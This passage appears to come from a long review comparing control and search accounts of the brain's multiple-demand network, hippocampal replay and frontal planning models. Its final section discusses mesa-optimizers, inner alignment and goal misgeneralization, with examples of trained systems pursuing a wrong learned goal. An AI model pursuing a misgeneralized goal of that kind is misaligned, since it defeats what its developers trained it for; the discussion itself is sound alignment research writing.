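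The choice of comparison may partly explain this difference. The deduction contrast compares two kinds of deduction, whereas the matrix contrast compares hard items with easy ones that people could solve at a glance. MD cortex might be highly active during both kinds of deduction, so that its activity cancels out in the subtraction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deductive‐reasoning brain networks*, pooled 38 articles and found that deduction activated left parietal, frontal and insular regions relative to baseline tasks. These locations resemble parts of the MD network, though a map of pooled peaks can't separate MD regions from their close neighbours.

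Practice could matter too. The deduction task repeated the same two forms of argument with new words, while every induction trial had a new rule. Someone who has judged a dozen cases of modus tollens may recognise the form without reasoning it through, even if they still judge it more slowly than modus ponens. The induction task also gave feedback after every guess, and people had to remember earlier examples and failed rules. The rise in MD activity could come from any of these demands as well as from the search.

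A fairer comparison would use many unfamiliar forms of argument, including some that require people to try several suppositions, and would add a condition in which people read the same sentences without judging them. If MD activity did not rise with the number of suppositions, the reply that modus tollens involves too little search would fail.

### Reasoning without language cortex

If the multiple-demand network only controls and routes the work of other regions, some specialist region has to find the rule in the induction task. Kean and colleagues found that language cortex contributes little, even though it is an obvious candidate because a rule such as "write the list backwards" is easy to put into words. Sentences raised the language network's signal by 1.55 per cent more than nonwords did, but finding a rule raised it by only 0.26 per cent more than applying one. The matrix and deduction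 contrasts had no significant effect in this network (0.15 and −0.04).

The researchers also tested two men with severe aphasia after extensive damage to left frontal and temporal language areas. Both scored at or near chance on grammar tests. On paper versions of the induction task, one found 39 of 40 rules and the other 19 of 25, and neither differed significantly from healthy controls. On a standard matrix test they got 26 and 25 of 30 items right, 1.8 and 2.3 standard deviations above the average for their ages. They could also use gestures or a sketch to convey the rules they had found, according to an account of the study from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences (2026), *Separating logic and language*.

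Two patients are enough to show that a person can find such rules without much working language. This means that if the network only controls and routes work, some other region must be able to find the rules. The patients didn't take the deduction test, which is verbal, so they provide no direct evidence about "if… then" arguments.

### A proposed network for abstract reasoning

The same laboratory has reported one candidate. In *Deductive and Inductive Processing Dissociate in the Human Brain*, a short report on 16 people, Kean, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2024) searched the whole brain for regions that responded more to modus tollens than to modus ponens. They found 20, of which only two, both in the left frontal lobe, showed no response to the spatial memory task.

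Those two regions can't overlap much with the MD network, because the researchers selected them for not responding to the kind of task used to define it. The other 18 apparently did respond to spatial memory to some extent, so deduction and MD activity may be less separate than they appear in the average over the whole network.

The October 2025 preprint *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* reports a network of frontal areas that is distinct from the MD network and from the networks for language, physical reasoning and social reasoning. These areas respond strongly during deduction, induction, matrix problems, and multiplication and division. Kean and colleagues still cited it as a preprint in their July 2026 article.

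This description differs from the one in the 2024 poster *Deduction and Induction Dissociate* (Kean, Fung and colleagues). The poster reported that the two left frontal regions responded only weakly to induction, no more than to easy deduction, and were unresponsive to arithmetic and physical judgments. The newer work may define the regions differently or have enough data to detect responses that the earlier study missed. The network's range of functions remains uncertain until another group maps it.

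If the preprint is right, the frontal network could be the specialist required by the control-and-routing interpretation, proposing new rules while MD cortex keeps track of the examples, goals and failed rules. But the frontal network's apparently broad role also suggests a version of the problem-solving interpretation in which general search happens next to the MD network. Both networks are active during induction, and activity alone can't show which of them produces the candidate rules.

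The lesion studies would have trouble separating the two, because their MD maps did not mark out this network and damage to frontal cortex could easily affect both. The studies also don't point clearly to the left side. *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025) used lesion mapping and linked deduction to the right frontal lobe.

### Reading computer code

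Predicting the output of a computer program is demanding but requires little search, because the program specifies each step. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, scanned 24 people who knew Python, a text-based programming language, and 19 adults who knew ScratchJr, a graphical language for young children. Every problem was written both in code and in ordinary sentences. Each person saw one version of each problem and predicted the result.

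The sentence and code versions required the same operations, such as adding up certain numbers or picturing a short animation. MD regions responded more to code, by 1.03 units in Python and 1.38 in ScratchJr, even though the sentence versions generally took longer to answer. If MD activity mainly reflected the work of reaching the answer, the two versions should have produced similar activity. The code versions also required participants to interpret symbols and combine them into a representation of the whole program, which is closer to assembling a task than to searching for a solution. People might search through several interpretations of a difficult program, but these participants were proficient and the programs were short.

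MD activity was higher for code than for reading nonwords such as "blicket", by 2.17 units in Python and 1.23 in ScratchJr. By subtraction, the sentence versions of the Python problems exceeded nonwords by about 1.1 units, while the sentence versions of the ScratchJr problems did not exceed them. People can therefore work out what an animation will do from a description with no more MD activity than they need to read nonwords. The ScratchJr problems were probably easy, but people still had to work out the answers themselves.

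In *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020) studied 15 programmers with an average of 11 years' experience. The programmers either judged whether a short function would produce a given output or memorised "fake code", made by scrambling the words and symbols on each line. They took longer on fake code (2.03 seconds against 1.73), yet real code produced more activity in left frontal and parietal cortex. Patterns of activity there also distinguished two kinds of program structure, loops and conditionals, with 65 to 67 per cent accuracy (chance was 50).

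The code response overlapped most with the response to formal logic. This need not conflict with the lack of an MD response to deduction, because Liu and colleagues compared logic problems with a language task rather than with easier logic. People took 6.5 seconds on the logic problems and got 82 per cent right, compared with 4.0 seconds and 98 per cent on the language task. The comparison with language therefore captures both formal reasoning and much of the general effort that the deduction contrast removes.

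Brain activity for code overlapped less with activity for a simple task in which people had to ignore conflicting cues. In the frontal lobe, the simple task activated an area close to motor cortex, while code and logic also activated areas further forward. These forward areas might belong to the separate network that the preprint describes. Or simple tasks might engage only part of the MD network, and harder ones more of it.

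### Predicting how blocks will fall

One theory holds that when people judge where an object will fall, the brain simulates its motion, much as a video game's physics engine does. Planning also requires predicting what will happen next, so it matters whether this simulation happens inside the MD network.

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physical reasoning*, showed 40 people videos of unstable towers of yellow and blue blocks on a floor that was red on one side and green on the other. In one condition, people judged which side more blocks would land on. In the other, they watched the same videos and judged whether the tower had more yellow or more blue blocks. The two judgments were equally difficult, so a region that responds only to effort should respond equally to both.

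The physical judgment produced more activity in a set of frontal and parietal areas. The researchers also mapped the MD network in 29 of the participants and found that it overlapped with the physical-reasoning areas. But the two kinds of task produced different fine-grained patterns of activity, and the two sets of regions responded differently across tasks. Kean and colleagues conclude that physical reasoning doesn't rely only on the abstract reasoning that the MD network supports.

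Different activity patterns alone are weak evidence for separate systems. Kean and colleagues found in 2024 that induction and spatial memory also produce different patterns within the MD network, although both engage it strongly. Behaviour provides some further evidence for a separation, since a 2024 study by Mitko and others found that skill at physical reasoning is separable from both spatial ability and fluid intelligence. If physical reasoning relied mainly on a general search process in MD cortex, people with high fluid intelligence should be good at it too.

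The MD network could still solve problems itself even if the brain has a separate physics engine, since MD cortex might send possible actions to that engine and evaluate the predicted results. The tower task doesn't test this, because people predict one event and have no actions to choose between.

### Demanding tasks with little to solve

Memory tasks pose the opposite problem for a search account. Of the 20 MD regions Ivanova and colleagues examined, only three responded more to Python problems than to remembering the locations of eight squares, and none responded more to ScratchJr problems. So holding those locations in mind for several seconds engages most of the network about as strongly as working out what a program does. The same is true of n-back tasks, in which people compare each item with an earlier one.

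The network could solve problems itself and still be active during memory tasks, because searching for a solution requires holding candidates in mind to compare them. A memory task would then use part of the search machinery without starting a search. But a controller also has to hold information while other regions use it, so the problem-solving account is hard to test with activity alone.

Other changes to a task can raise MD activity without changing the basic problem. In *Progressive recruitment of the frontoparietal multiple-demand system* (Shashidhara, Duncan and others, 2019), people found routes through a maze. Simple conditions activated only the more posterior MD regions, but combining two tasks, adding time pressure or offering a large reward increased activity across the network. This pattern supports the idea that code and logic activate regions further forward in the frontal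 lobe because they engage more of the MD network.

The theory of the expected value of control predicts the effect of reward, since a larger reward justifies stronger control. But people might also consider more routes when more money is at stake, so the result also fits a search account. The effect of complexity is similarly ambiguous, because a harder maze task may give people both more to organise and more routes to compare.

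Simple visual judgments separate these demands better. In *Response of the multiple-demand network during simple stimulus discriminations*, Wen, Mitchell and Duncan (2018) asked people which way a cloud of dots was moving. They made the judgment harder over six levels, either by having fewer dots move together or by making irrelevant dots more noticeable. Even these large changes in difficulty had little effect on MD activity, but more complex rules for responding raised it as usual.

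An extra rule gives people more to organise but no more solutions to search through, so the contrast within this experiment favours control. However, ignoring noticeable distractors is a standard example of controlled attention, and making that harder barely changed the response, which limits the kind of control the network could be exerting. The network seems to respond more to the number of parts people have to combine than to difficulty in general. That would explain the strong responses to code and complex rules, and perhaps the lack of response to modus tollens, which has the same premises and conclusion to combine as the easier argument. It doesn't explain as easily why finding a rule in a list of digits engages the network more than applying it, unless remembered examples and failed guesses also count as parts.

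## Where planning happens: hippocampus or prefrontal cortex

Planning is the clearest case of search, because a planner has to predict where possible steps lead and choose between them. The multiple-demand (MD) network might do this itself, or it might pass a goal to a region outside the network and act on the result. The main candidate is the hippocampus, which lies deep in the temporal lobe and is important for memory and navigation.

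### Place cells and replay

The hippocampus contains place cells, which each fire when the animal is in a particular place. As a rat runs down a corridor, its place cells fire one after another. According to *Is there a pilot in the brain?*, when the rat later stops, the same cells sometimes fire again in the same order, but the whole sequence takes only about 50 to 100 milliseconds. Neuroscientists call this replay. They first observed it during sleep and later in animals that were awake but still.

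Place cells can also trace a path the animal hasn't taken yet. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded from rats that alternated between a fixed home location, where they knew there was a reward, and other locations that changed each trial. Just before a rat set off for home, its place cells often fired in a sequence running from its current position to home. *The Role of Hp-NCL Network in Goal-Directed Routing Information Encoding of Bird*, a review that also covers rats, notes that such sequences occur even when the animal starts from a new position, so they can't all be repeats of a recent journey.

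A hippocampal sequence that ends at the goal may be a candidate solution, or the hippocampus may only be rehearsing a route that another region has already chosen. Recordings from the hippocampus alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Choosing what to replay

An animal could replay any part of its surroundings, and most of them would be irrelevant to what it does next. In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a rule for choosing between them. In their theory, each replayed step updates the brain's estimate of how much reward an action leads to. As *Exploring replay* explains, an update is useful only if it changes what the animal would do. The priority of a replay is therefore:

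priority = gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the animal can expect from making better choices at the replayed place. Need is how often the animal will visit that place, with earlier visits counting more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that at a nearby junction the left branch is worth 2 and the right branch is worth 1. A replay raises the probability of turning left from 0.25 to 0.75, so the gain is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the need is 0.8, the priority is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Replaying a distant junction might have a gain of 2 but a need of only 0.1, for a priority of 0.2. The animal should replay the nearby junction first, although the gain there is only a quarter as large.

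Need is higher for places ahead of the animal, while an unexpected outcome produces gain at the places it has just left. *Reservoir computing model of prefrontal cortex creates novel combinations* notes that the rule therefore predicts mostly forward sequences before a run and reverse sequences after it.

But the brain would have to know a replay's effect before deciding whether to run it. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* avoids this problem by selecting experiences for replay according to how often they have occurred and how the environment is laid out. Simulated animals that use this simpler method learn almost as well. The brain therefore doesn't need a separate search to choose what to simulate, and the hippocampus might make the choice without instructions from frontal cortex.

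### Silencing or removing the hippocampus

To test whether planning depends on the hippocampus, researchers need a task in which animals that plan behave differently from animals that don't. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* describes a rat version of one such task, the two-step task. A rat chooses one of two ports. One choice opens a left outcome port 80 per cent of the time and a right one 20 per cent of the time, and the other choice reverses these odds. One outcome port gives water 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent of the time, and these probabilities swap without warning. When the right outcome port is more likely to give water, the choice that usually opens it leads to water with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the other choice does so with a probability of 0.32.

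The informative trials have an unlikely transition. Suppose the rat makes the choice that usually opens the left port, but the right port opens and gives water. A rat that repeats rewarded choices, a strategy known as model-free, will make the same choice again. A rat with a model of the task will switch, because the other choice is more likely to open the right port.

Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2017), in *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning*, used this task while temporarily silencing parts of rats' brains with the drug muscimol. Silencing either the dorsal hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe, made the rats' choices less model-based, according to *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*. Most of the orbitofrontal cortex lies outside the MD network, so even the orbitofrontal result provides little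 evidence about MD cortex.

In *Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory*, Vikbladh, Meager and colleagues (2019) gave a similar task to 19 people with epilepsy and 19 healthy controls. Surgeons had removed the front of one temporal lobe from each patient, including, on average, more than half of the hippocampus on that side. The controls used a fairly even mixture of model-based and model-free strategies, while the patients relied more on the model-free one (p = 0.043). Planning was worse in patients who had lost more of the right hippocampus, even after adjustment for total lesion size (p = 0.005). Damage to the left hippocampus had no significant effect.

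The surgery also removed neighbouring cortex and part of the amygdala, and years of epilepsy may have affected the rest of the brain. The rat experiment targeted the hippocampus more precisely, but rats need so much training that they may learn a switching rule that only looks like planning. As Vikbladh and colleagues point out, their patients had little training, so the two studies partly make up for each other's weaknesses.

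Other experiments limit the conclusion. Vikbladh and colleagues cite work in which hippocampal lesions had negligible effects on rats' ability to adjust their lever-pressing when a food lost its value, another standard sign of model-based behaviour. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals without a functioning hippocampus can take new routes to a goal that stays in one place. The hippocampus therefore contributes to some planning but isn't necessary for every choice that depends on knowledge of outcomes. The two-step task also requires very little search, since the animal has only two options and each leads to one of two outcomes.

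### Planning now or learning for later

Even if planning needs the hippocampus, replay might not be the reason. *Awake replay* (2025), a review of rodent studies, found only marginal evidence that replay guides the choice an animal is about to make. It favours two other functions: learning from imagined experience for later use, and marking memories for storage during sleep.

The evidence that replay supports planning is stronger in people. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found more replay of possible future paths before a choice when planning was more beneficial. After people learned the outcome, replay favoured paths they had visited less recently, as expected if replay preserves memories. Replay may therefore serve both functions at different times.

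Recordings from rats doing the two-step task also suggest that some planning happens before the next choice is due. Venditto, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in the Hippocampus*, recorded from four rats in the pauses between trials. When a reward followed a likely transition, hippocampal activity tended to represent the choice the rat had just made, but when it followed an unlikely transition, the activity tended to represent the other choice, which is the one a planner should make next. This pattern appeared in the second after the outcome and again in the second before the next trial. The hippocampus could be working out the better choice straight after the outcome and retrieving it later, or it could be receiving the answer from elsewhere.

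If replay mostly updates stored values, the brain searches in advance and only looks up the result when choosing. That would still count as search outside the MD network. It would also mean that scans taken while people choose could miss much of the planning.

The hippocampus may also produce options without selecting one. *Study suggests coordinated brain activation supports spatial learning and decision-making*, a news item reposted by Therapy Toronto, describes an experiment in which rats' forward replay covered all the possible future paths throughout learning. Replay that was coordinated with prefrontal activity, however, tracked what the rats did. Prefrontal cortex might therefore evaluate the hippocampal sequences and choose among them. The ventral striatum, a region below the cortex that is involved in reward, is another possible evaluator. Stoianov, Pennartz and colleagues (2018),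 in *Model-based spatial navigation in the hippocampus-ventral striatum circuit*, paired it with the hippocampus to model goal-directed navigation.

### Frontal damage and planning

The traditional evidence for frontal planning comes from the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people move coloured balls between three pegs to match a goal arrangement in as few moves as possible. Tim Shallice introduced it in 1982 and found that patients with damage to the left frontal lobe did worst. In 1990 Adrian Owen and others found that patients who had had frontal surgery needed more moves than healthy people to solve a computerised version. After the researchers allowed for slower movements, the patients took no longer than healthy people to think before the first move, but they spent longer thinking afterwards.

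This pattern suggests that the patients began without a complete plan and had to work out the rest as they went. They might have been unable to search far enough ahead, or they might have searched normally but lost track of the subgoals or started before they had finished searching.

A harder game measures more directly how far ahead patients look. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* reports that patients with damage to the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes played worse at Four-in-a-Row, tending to overlook relevant information and search less deeply into the future. On a two-step task, the same patients did no worse than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere, but no group showed evidence of model-based planning, which casts some doubt on the task as a measure of planning. A short task may also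 be too easy to reveal a loss of depth. Ventromedial cortex lies outside the MD core, so these results show that prefrontal cortex contributes to planning, but not that the MD network does.

Scans of healthy people also point to several frontal areas. In 2017 Raphael Kaplan and others had people plan the shortest path through unfamiliar mazes with one or two choice points. A region at the side of the frontal pole responded when the second choice was difficult but not when the first was, while a region near the midline was sensitive to both. Hippocampal activity during planning was related to how well people later chose, and the hippocampus was more strongly coupled with the midline region before correct choices than incorrect ones. So parts of frontal cortex respond to a decision one step beyond the next move, as a search process would. The coupling suggests they do so with the hippocampus,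 though it doesn't show which region supplies the possible paths.

### Choosing a move in a maze

The experiment that led Mione and colleagues to restate their idea of an internal task model compared planning-like behaviour in humans and monkeys. In the human version, 34 people moved through a grid with their eyes. One of four goal locations appeared for 0.6 seconds. At each step, only two neighbouring locations were open, and the person had to choose the one that led towards the goal, if either did. Problems took two, four or six steps. In the control task there was no goal and only one location was open at each step, so people made similar eye movements without having to choose.

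The maze produced more activity than the control task in all ten core MD areas. It also strongly activated the dorsal attention network. The pattern was much the same when the researchers used only the two-step problems, or when people responded with buttons instead of eye movements.

The two monkeys did a version in which every problem took two steps. Their combined data resembled the human map on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, around the insula and in a small posterior temporal patch. In lateral frontal cortex, however, they had one large active area where humans had several. Activity spread into the lower part of lateral frontal cortex in only one monkey, and only the other showed parietal activity. Even with a lenient threshold, the two had no parietal activity in common.

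A reviewer of an earlier version of the study by Mione and colleagues objected that the experiment used only one of the many tasks that activate the human MD network. This seriously weakens the claim that monkeys have the same network, and the differences between the animals weaken it further. Another reviewer suspected that blurring the monkey scans had merged separate frontal patches, and that including failed trials had mixed planning with reactions to errors. The published version adds analyses with less blurring and with correct trials only, and both gave similar maps.

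The human result is much stronger, but it doesn't show that MD cortex looks ahead. Suppose the goal is one square up and one square to the right, and the open moves are right and left. Moving right leaves the person one step from the goal, and moving left leaves them three steps away. They can choose correctly by comparing those distances, without imagining later moves. Looking further ahead would have helped little, because people learned which locations were open only when they reached each step. The maze also required them to remember the goal, which the control task didn't. The extra MD activity could therefore come from remembering the goal and choosing the move that ends closer to it.

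The brain may have an even simpler way to head for a goal. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, found that many place cells in rats fire more strongly when the animal faces a certain point. The cells' preferred points cluster near the goal and move when the goal moves. Together the cells act rather like a compass that points to the goal, which a rat could follow without simulating routes. This would fail only where the rat must first move away from the goal to reach it.

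### Future moves in frontal cells

In *Neural dynamics of an extended frontal lobe network in goal-subgoal problem solving*, Mione, Achterberg and colleagues recorded from nerve cells in four frontal regions while monkeys solved mazes on a screen. These regions may correspond to human MD areas. Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex strongly represented what the monkey saw and where it was in the maze. The inner surface of the frontal lobe represented the goal most steadily. Signals for the next move appeared fastest in ventrolateral prefrontal and dorsal premotor cortex, and a region around the insula responded when the monkey had to revise a route it had prepared. All four regions also carried an abstract signal of progress through each problem.

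A controller and a search process would both need this information. Only signs of moves that the monkey considered and rejected would point to search.

There is stronger evidence that frontal cortex represents moves well before the monkey makes them. In another experiment, monkeys moved a cursor to a goal that was usually three moves away. As *Increased Firing Irregularity as an Emergent Property of Neural-State Transition* describes, the researchers kept changing which arm movement moved the cursor in which direction, so that they could distinguish planned cursor movements from arm movements. Before the first move, some cells in lateral prefrontal cortex fired for a particular cursor movement at a particular step, such as "left" on the third move. Activity in primary motor cortex mostly reflected the arm movements. Parietal cortex may represent routes too. In a study described in *Thinking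 in spatial terms*, about a quarter of the cells recorded in parietal area 7a responded to the direction of a path that the monkey followed only in its mind.

However, a region can represent a whole plan without having worked it out. Monkeys also learn such tasks slowly. *The prefrontal cortex* mentions that rhesus monkeys needed more than three months of daily practice to succeed on 90 per cent of trials in a task with three-move plans. After that much training, a monkey may recall a familiar route instead of working out a new one.

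### A plan worked out inside frontal cortex

*Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how these cells could do the planning themselves. In its model, separate groups of cells represent all the steps of a plan at once and exchange signals until they settle on a route from the start to the goal. Many other models simulate a route one step at a time, so the first step is no longer active when the last one is.

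For the cursor maze, the model has a group of cells for each of five actions (up, down, left, right and stay) at each of three steps. These 15 groups can represent 125 different plans (5 × 5 × 5). In one simulated maze, the goal is one row up and two columns to the left, and walls allow only "up" or "down" as the first move. Planning proceeds roughly as follows:

1. When the goal appears, it excites actions that would lead to it and inhibits actions that would not.
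2. Moves blocked by a wall, such as "left" on the first step, lose activity at once.
3. Several possible moves gain activity together, including "down" on the first step and "right" on the second.
4. The groups for "up", "left" and "left" win the competition and stay active as a memory of the plan.

This model is close to what the problem-solving view requires, because it produces alternatives, compares them with the goal and rejects the worse ones, all inside frontal cortex. It also makes the testable prediction that cells for rejected moves should become briefly active and then fall silent, while cells for impossible moves should never become active.

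The model reproduces the simultaneous coding found in monkeys, but the researchers built it to explain such recordings, so the match is only modest evidence for it. They also gave the model the maze's layout, as connections that specify where each action leads. An animal in a new maze would have to learn that layout first, and the hippocampus is the obvious place to look for it. The model also needs another set of action groups for every extra step, so it may be hard to extend to long plans.

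### A network that decides when to simulate

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) divides the work of planning between regions. A recurrent neural network, whose activity at each moment depends partly on its activity the moment before, represents prefrontal cortex together with connected parts of the striatum and thalamus. At each moment the network can either move through a maze or run a rollout, an imagined sequence of up to eight moves. A learned model of the maze represents the hippocampus and predicts where the imagined moves would lead. The network then receives the sequence and a prediction of whether those moves reached the goal.

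A real move takes 400 milliseconds and a rollout takes 120, so a rollout saves time overall only if it avoids more than 0.3 moves on average. For example, a rollout with a one in ten chance of preventing a four-move detour would save an average of 0.4 moves and be worth running. The network learned when to plan through reward over eight million practice episodes, and its connections then stayed fixed while it navigated new mazes.

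The network reached the goal in fewer moves when the researchers forced it to run more rollouts, up to at least 15, before setting off. The benefit was much smaller when they withheld the rollouts' results, so it didn't come merely from extra processing time. The network became more likely to take a rollout's first imagined move if the rollout reached the goal, and less likely if it failed. Performance also fell when the researchers kept the number of rollouts the same but shuffled their timing.

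Jensen and colleagues compared the network with 94 people who did the same task. People thought for longer, and the network ran more rollouts, when the goal was further away and at the start of each trial. Across individual moves, the network's probability of running a rollout correlated with people's thinking time at only 0.19, and at 0.07 after adjusting for distance to the goal. Distance alone correlated more strongly with thinking time, at 0.27. The network therefore captures the general pattern of human thinking times but explains little of the variation from move to move.

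The researchers also reanalysed hippocampal recordings from rats in a maze whose walls and home location changed between sessions. As in the model, replays tended to respect the current walls and pass through the goal. Rats were more likely to take the first replayed step when the replay had reached the goal, but not on trials where they didn't know where the reward was. When a rat had at least three replays before moving, later replays were more likely to reach the goal than the first, as expected if each replay improves the plan. The increase was convincing for the third replay (p = 0.009) but not for the second (p = 0.068). It might also have arisen because rats stop replaying once a replay reaches the goal. The researchers could rule this out in the model but not in the rats.

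### Comparing the two divisions of labour

| Part of planning | Jensen and colleagues | Donnarumma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Propose possible moves | Prefrontal network, one sequence at a time | Prefrontal cells, all steps in parallel |
| Predict where they lead | Hippocampal model of the maze | Prefrontal cells that represent locations |
| Check whether they reach the goal | Hippocampal model, which reports the result | Prefrontal cells, through signals from the goal |
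| Change the choice | Prefrontal network | Prefrontal cells |
| Decide when to plan | Prefrontal network, from past reward | Planning begins when the goal appears |

In the model by Jensen and colleagues, neither the prefrontal cortex nor the hippocampus finds the route alone. The prefrontal network activates another system and uses its output, which fits control and routing. But it also generates the imagined moves from its own current preferences and revises those preferences afterwards. Assigning these roles to separate regions is an interpretation, because in the simulation the model of the maze learns from the activity of the same network that makes the choices.

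A recent animal study fits the idea that frontal cortex influences what the hippocampus simulates. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* reports that hippocampal sequences in the seconds before an animal moved differed according to where it was about to go. The paper attributes such differences to goal signals from prefrontal cortex and the thalamus. On this account, those regions act as controllers by supplying the goal, while the hippocampus produces the sequence.

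Each model could be right in different situations. In a familiar maze, frontal cortex might have learned enough about where each move leads to plan by itself, which would explain why some goal-directed behaviour survives hippocampal damage. In a new maze, it might need the hippocampus to predict where moves lead. Researchers could test this by recording from lateral prefrontal cortex while silencing the hippocampus, in both well-practised and newly changed mazes. If frontal cells still represented a correct second and third move in the changed mazes, the search must be possible without the hippocampus. If they represented only the next move, or a route that ran through the new walls, frontal cortex would need the hippocampus to plan in those mazes.

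## Whether a learned controller of specialist modules is a mesa-optimizer

If frontal cortex decides when to simulate a route and the hippocampus does the simulating, it is unclear whether either region plans by itself or only the two together do. Similarly, AI safety researchers want to know whether training can produce an artificial neural network that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own, and whether a network that only directs specialist parts would count as one.

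### The definition

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The usual method of training a neural network, gradient descent, is itself an optimizer. It repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to improve the network's score on an objective that the programmers chose. Hubinger and colleagues call this process the base optimizer and its objective the base objective. If the trained network also runs such a search, they call it a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek "mesa", used here as the opposite of "meta". The objective it uses to compare options is the mesa-objective.

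A mesa-optimizer's search has to result from training. A game-playing network called TreeQN searches through possible future states, but its designers built that search in, so it is an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues think that a flexible enough network could learn a similar search.

The search also has to happen inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle well, but its designer did the searching. Image classifiers are usually similar, since training optimizes them to make few errors and they don't optimize anything themselves.

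A mesa-optimizer's objective matters because it can differ from the one used in training. Suppose programmers train a network to find its way through mazes, giving it a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red. A mesa-optimizer with the objective "reach something red" would score as well as one with the objective "reach a door". In a new maze with a blue door and a red object elsewhere, the mesa-optimizer with the "red" objective would go to the red object and get a reward of 0.

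In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger separates the problem of making the training objective match what people want (outer alignment) from the problem of making the model's own objective match the training objective (inner alignment). The maze network fails at inner alignment. However, a network could also head for red things out of learned habit, without comparing options. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the objective a system appears to pursue, judging by its behaviour.

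### Selection and control

Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that this definition leaves out a second kind of optimization. In selection, a process tries many options, gets feedback on each and outputs the best. Simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm, works this way, and only its final answer matters. In control, a system gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows a single path and corrects it using its sensors, and each correction affects what it can do next.

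A controller doesn't need to store a description of its goal. An ordinary thermostat stores the desired temperature, but a more complicated device could regulate temperature without any single part storing it. Plants achieve complicated results in the same way. A missile could model its target's movement and calculate a course with a formula, without comparing alternative courses. It would have an explicit goal and a model of the world, but it would not be an optimizer as "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) defines the term.

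The two kinds often occur together. A chess program is a controller because it plays each game once and every move counts, but it chooses its moves by search. Each evaluation takes computing time, so efficient search also needs some control to choose well which option to try next. Demski couldn't find one criterion that separates all cases, and suggests that the difference may lie partly in how we analyse a system.

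The distinction between search and control also applies to systems produced by training, where the two are called mesa-search and mesa-control. A mesa-searcher compares options internally, while a mesa-controller steers towards an outcome through learned responses. Some learned systems are hard to classify, such as a network that repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts and updates its estimates after each result. It improves with experience, but it tests options by acting on them. A commenter on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* would not normally call this search, and asks whether the distinction means much.

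*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* draws a similar distinction between searching among things themselves and searching a representation of them. Someone choosing a rock by weight can compare the rocks directly on a balance, or weigh each one, enter the results in a spreadsheet and search the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet method fails if the scale drifts or the data are corrupted, while direct comparison needs only a working balance. The workspace simulation of the Stroop task searched directly, by trial and error. A planner that imagines routes searches a model, so the quality of its choice depends on the model's accuracy. The 2019 definition fits search over a model much better, because the system compares the options internally.

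### Pursuing the wrong goal without a search

Matthew Barnett describes a system that could go wrong without any search in *Malign generalization without internal search*. A network learns to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad between two flags, and in training the pad is always red. The network might learn a few fixed rules:

- If red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45 per cent and the right at 50.
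- If red ground is to the right, swap the two settings.
- If red ground is directly below, run both at 35 per cent.

If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, these rules guide the craft skilfully into the crater. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, uses the term goal misgeneralization for cases where a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The paper distinguishes this from a failure of ability, as when a change in image contrast corrupts a game-playing agent's visual input. The lander's failure is goal misgeneralization, and the term applies whether or not the system searches.

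A few thruster rules are not very dangerous, so Barnett extends the example to rules that choose between powerful subroutines, such as one that proves theorems and one that finds the fastest route to Paris. Hubinger replies that this is ordinary optimization with an objective that depends on the situation. Barnett answers with the example of a person who is told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. It is simpler to say that this person follows a rule than to invent an objective that they maximize. Hubinger thinks such divided objectives are natural and fairly easy to find inside a network. He is more concerned about objectives that change as a result of the system's own optimization.

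They also disagree about how capable a system can become without search. Hubinger suspects, though he is unsure, that only optimization produces abilities robust enough to be seriously dangerous. Some subroutines in Barnett's larger example do search, so it doesn't refute this, but it shows that a wrong goal can come from outside the search. The route finder can work perfectly and still take the system to the wrong place if a faulty rule supplies the destination.

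Language model researchers have recently returned to the idea of a system made of separate conditional behaviours. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that developers refine these models on curated sets of tasks, which inevitably differ from the situations in which people use them.

### Three controllers for one robot

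Suppose a delivery robot has three specialist modules, for climbing stairs, riding the lift and driving up a ramp. Training has produced a controller that chooses between them. The programmers give 10 points for a delivery and subtract 1 for every minute taken. With invented numbers, the results for a heavy parcel are:

| Module | Chance of arrival | Minutes | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
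| Lift | 0.9 | 2 | 7 |
| Ramp | 0.9 | 5 | 4 |

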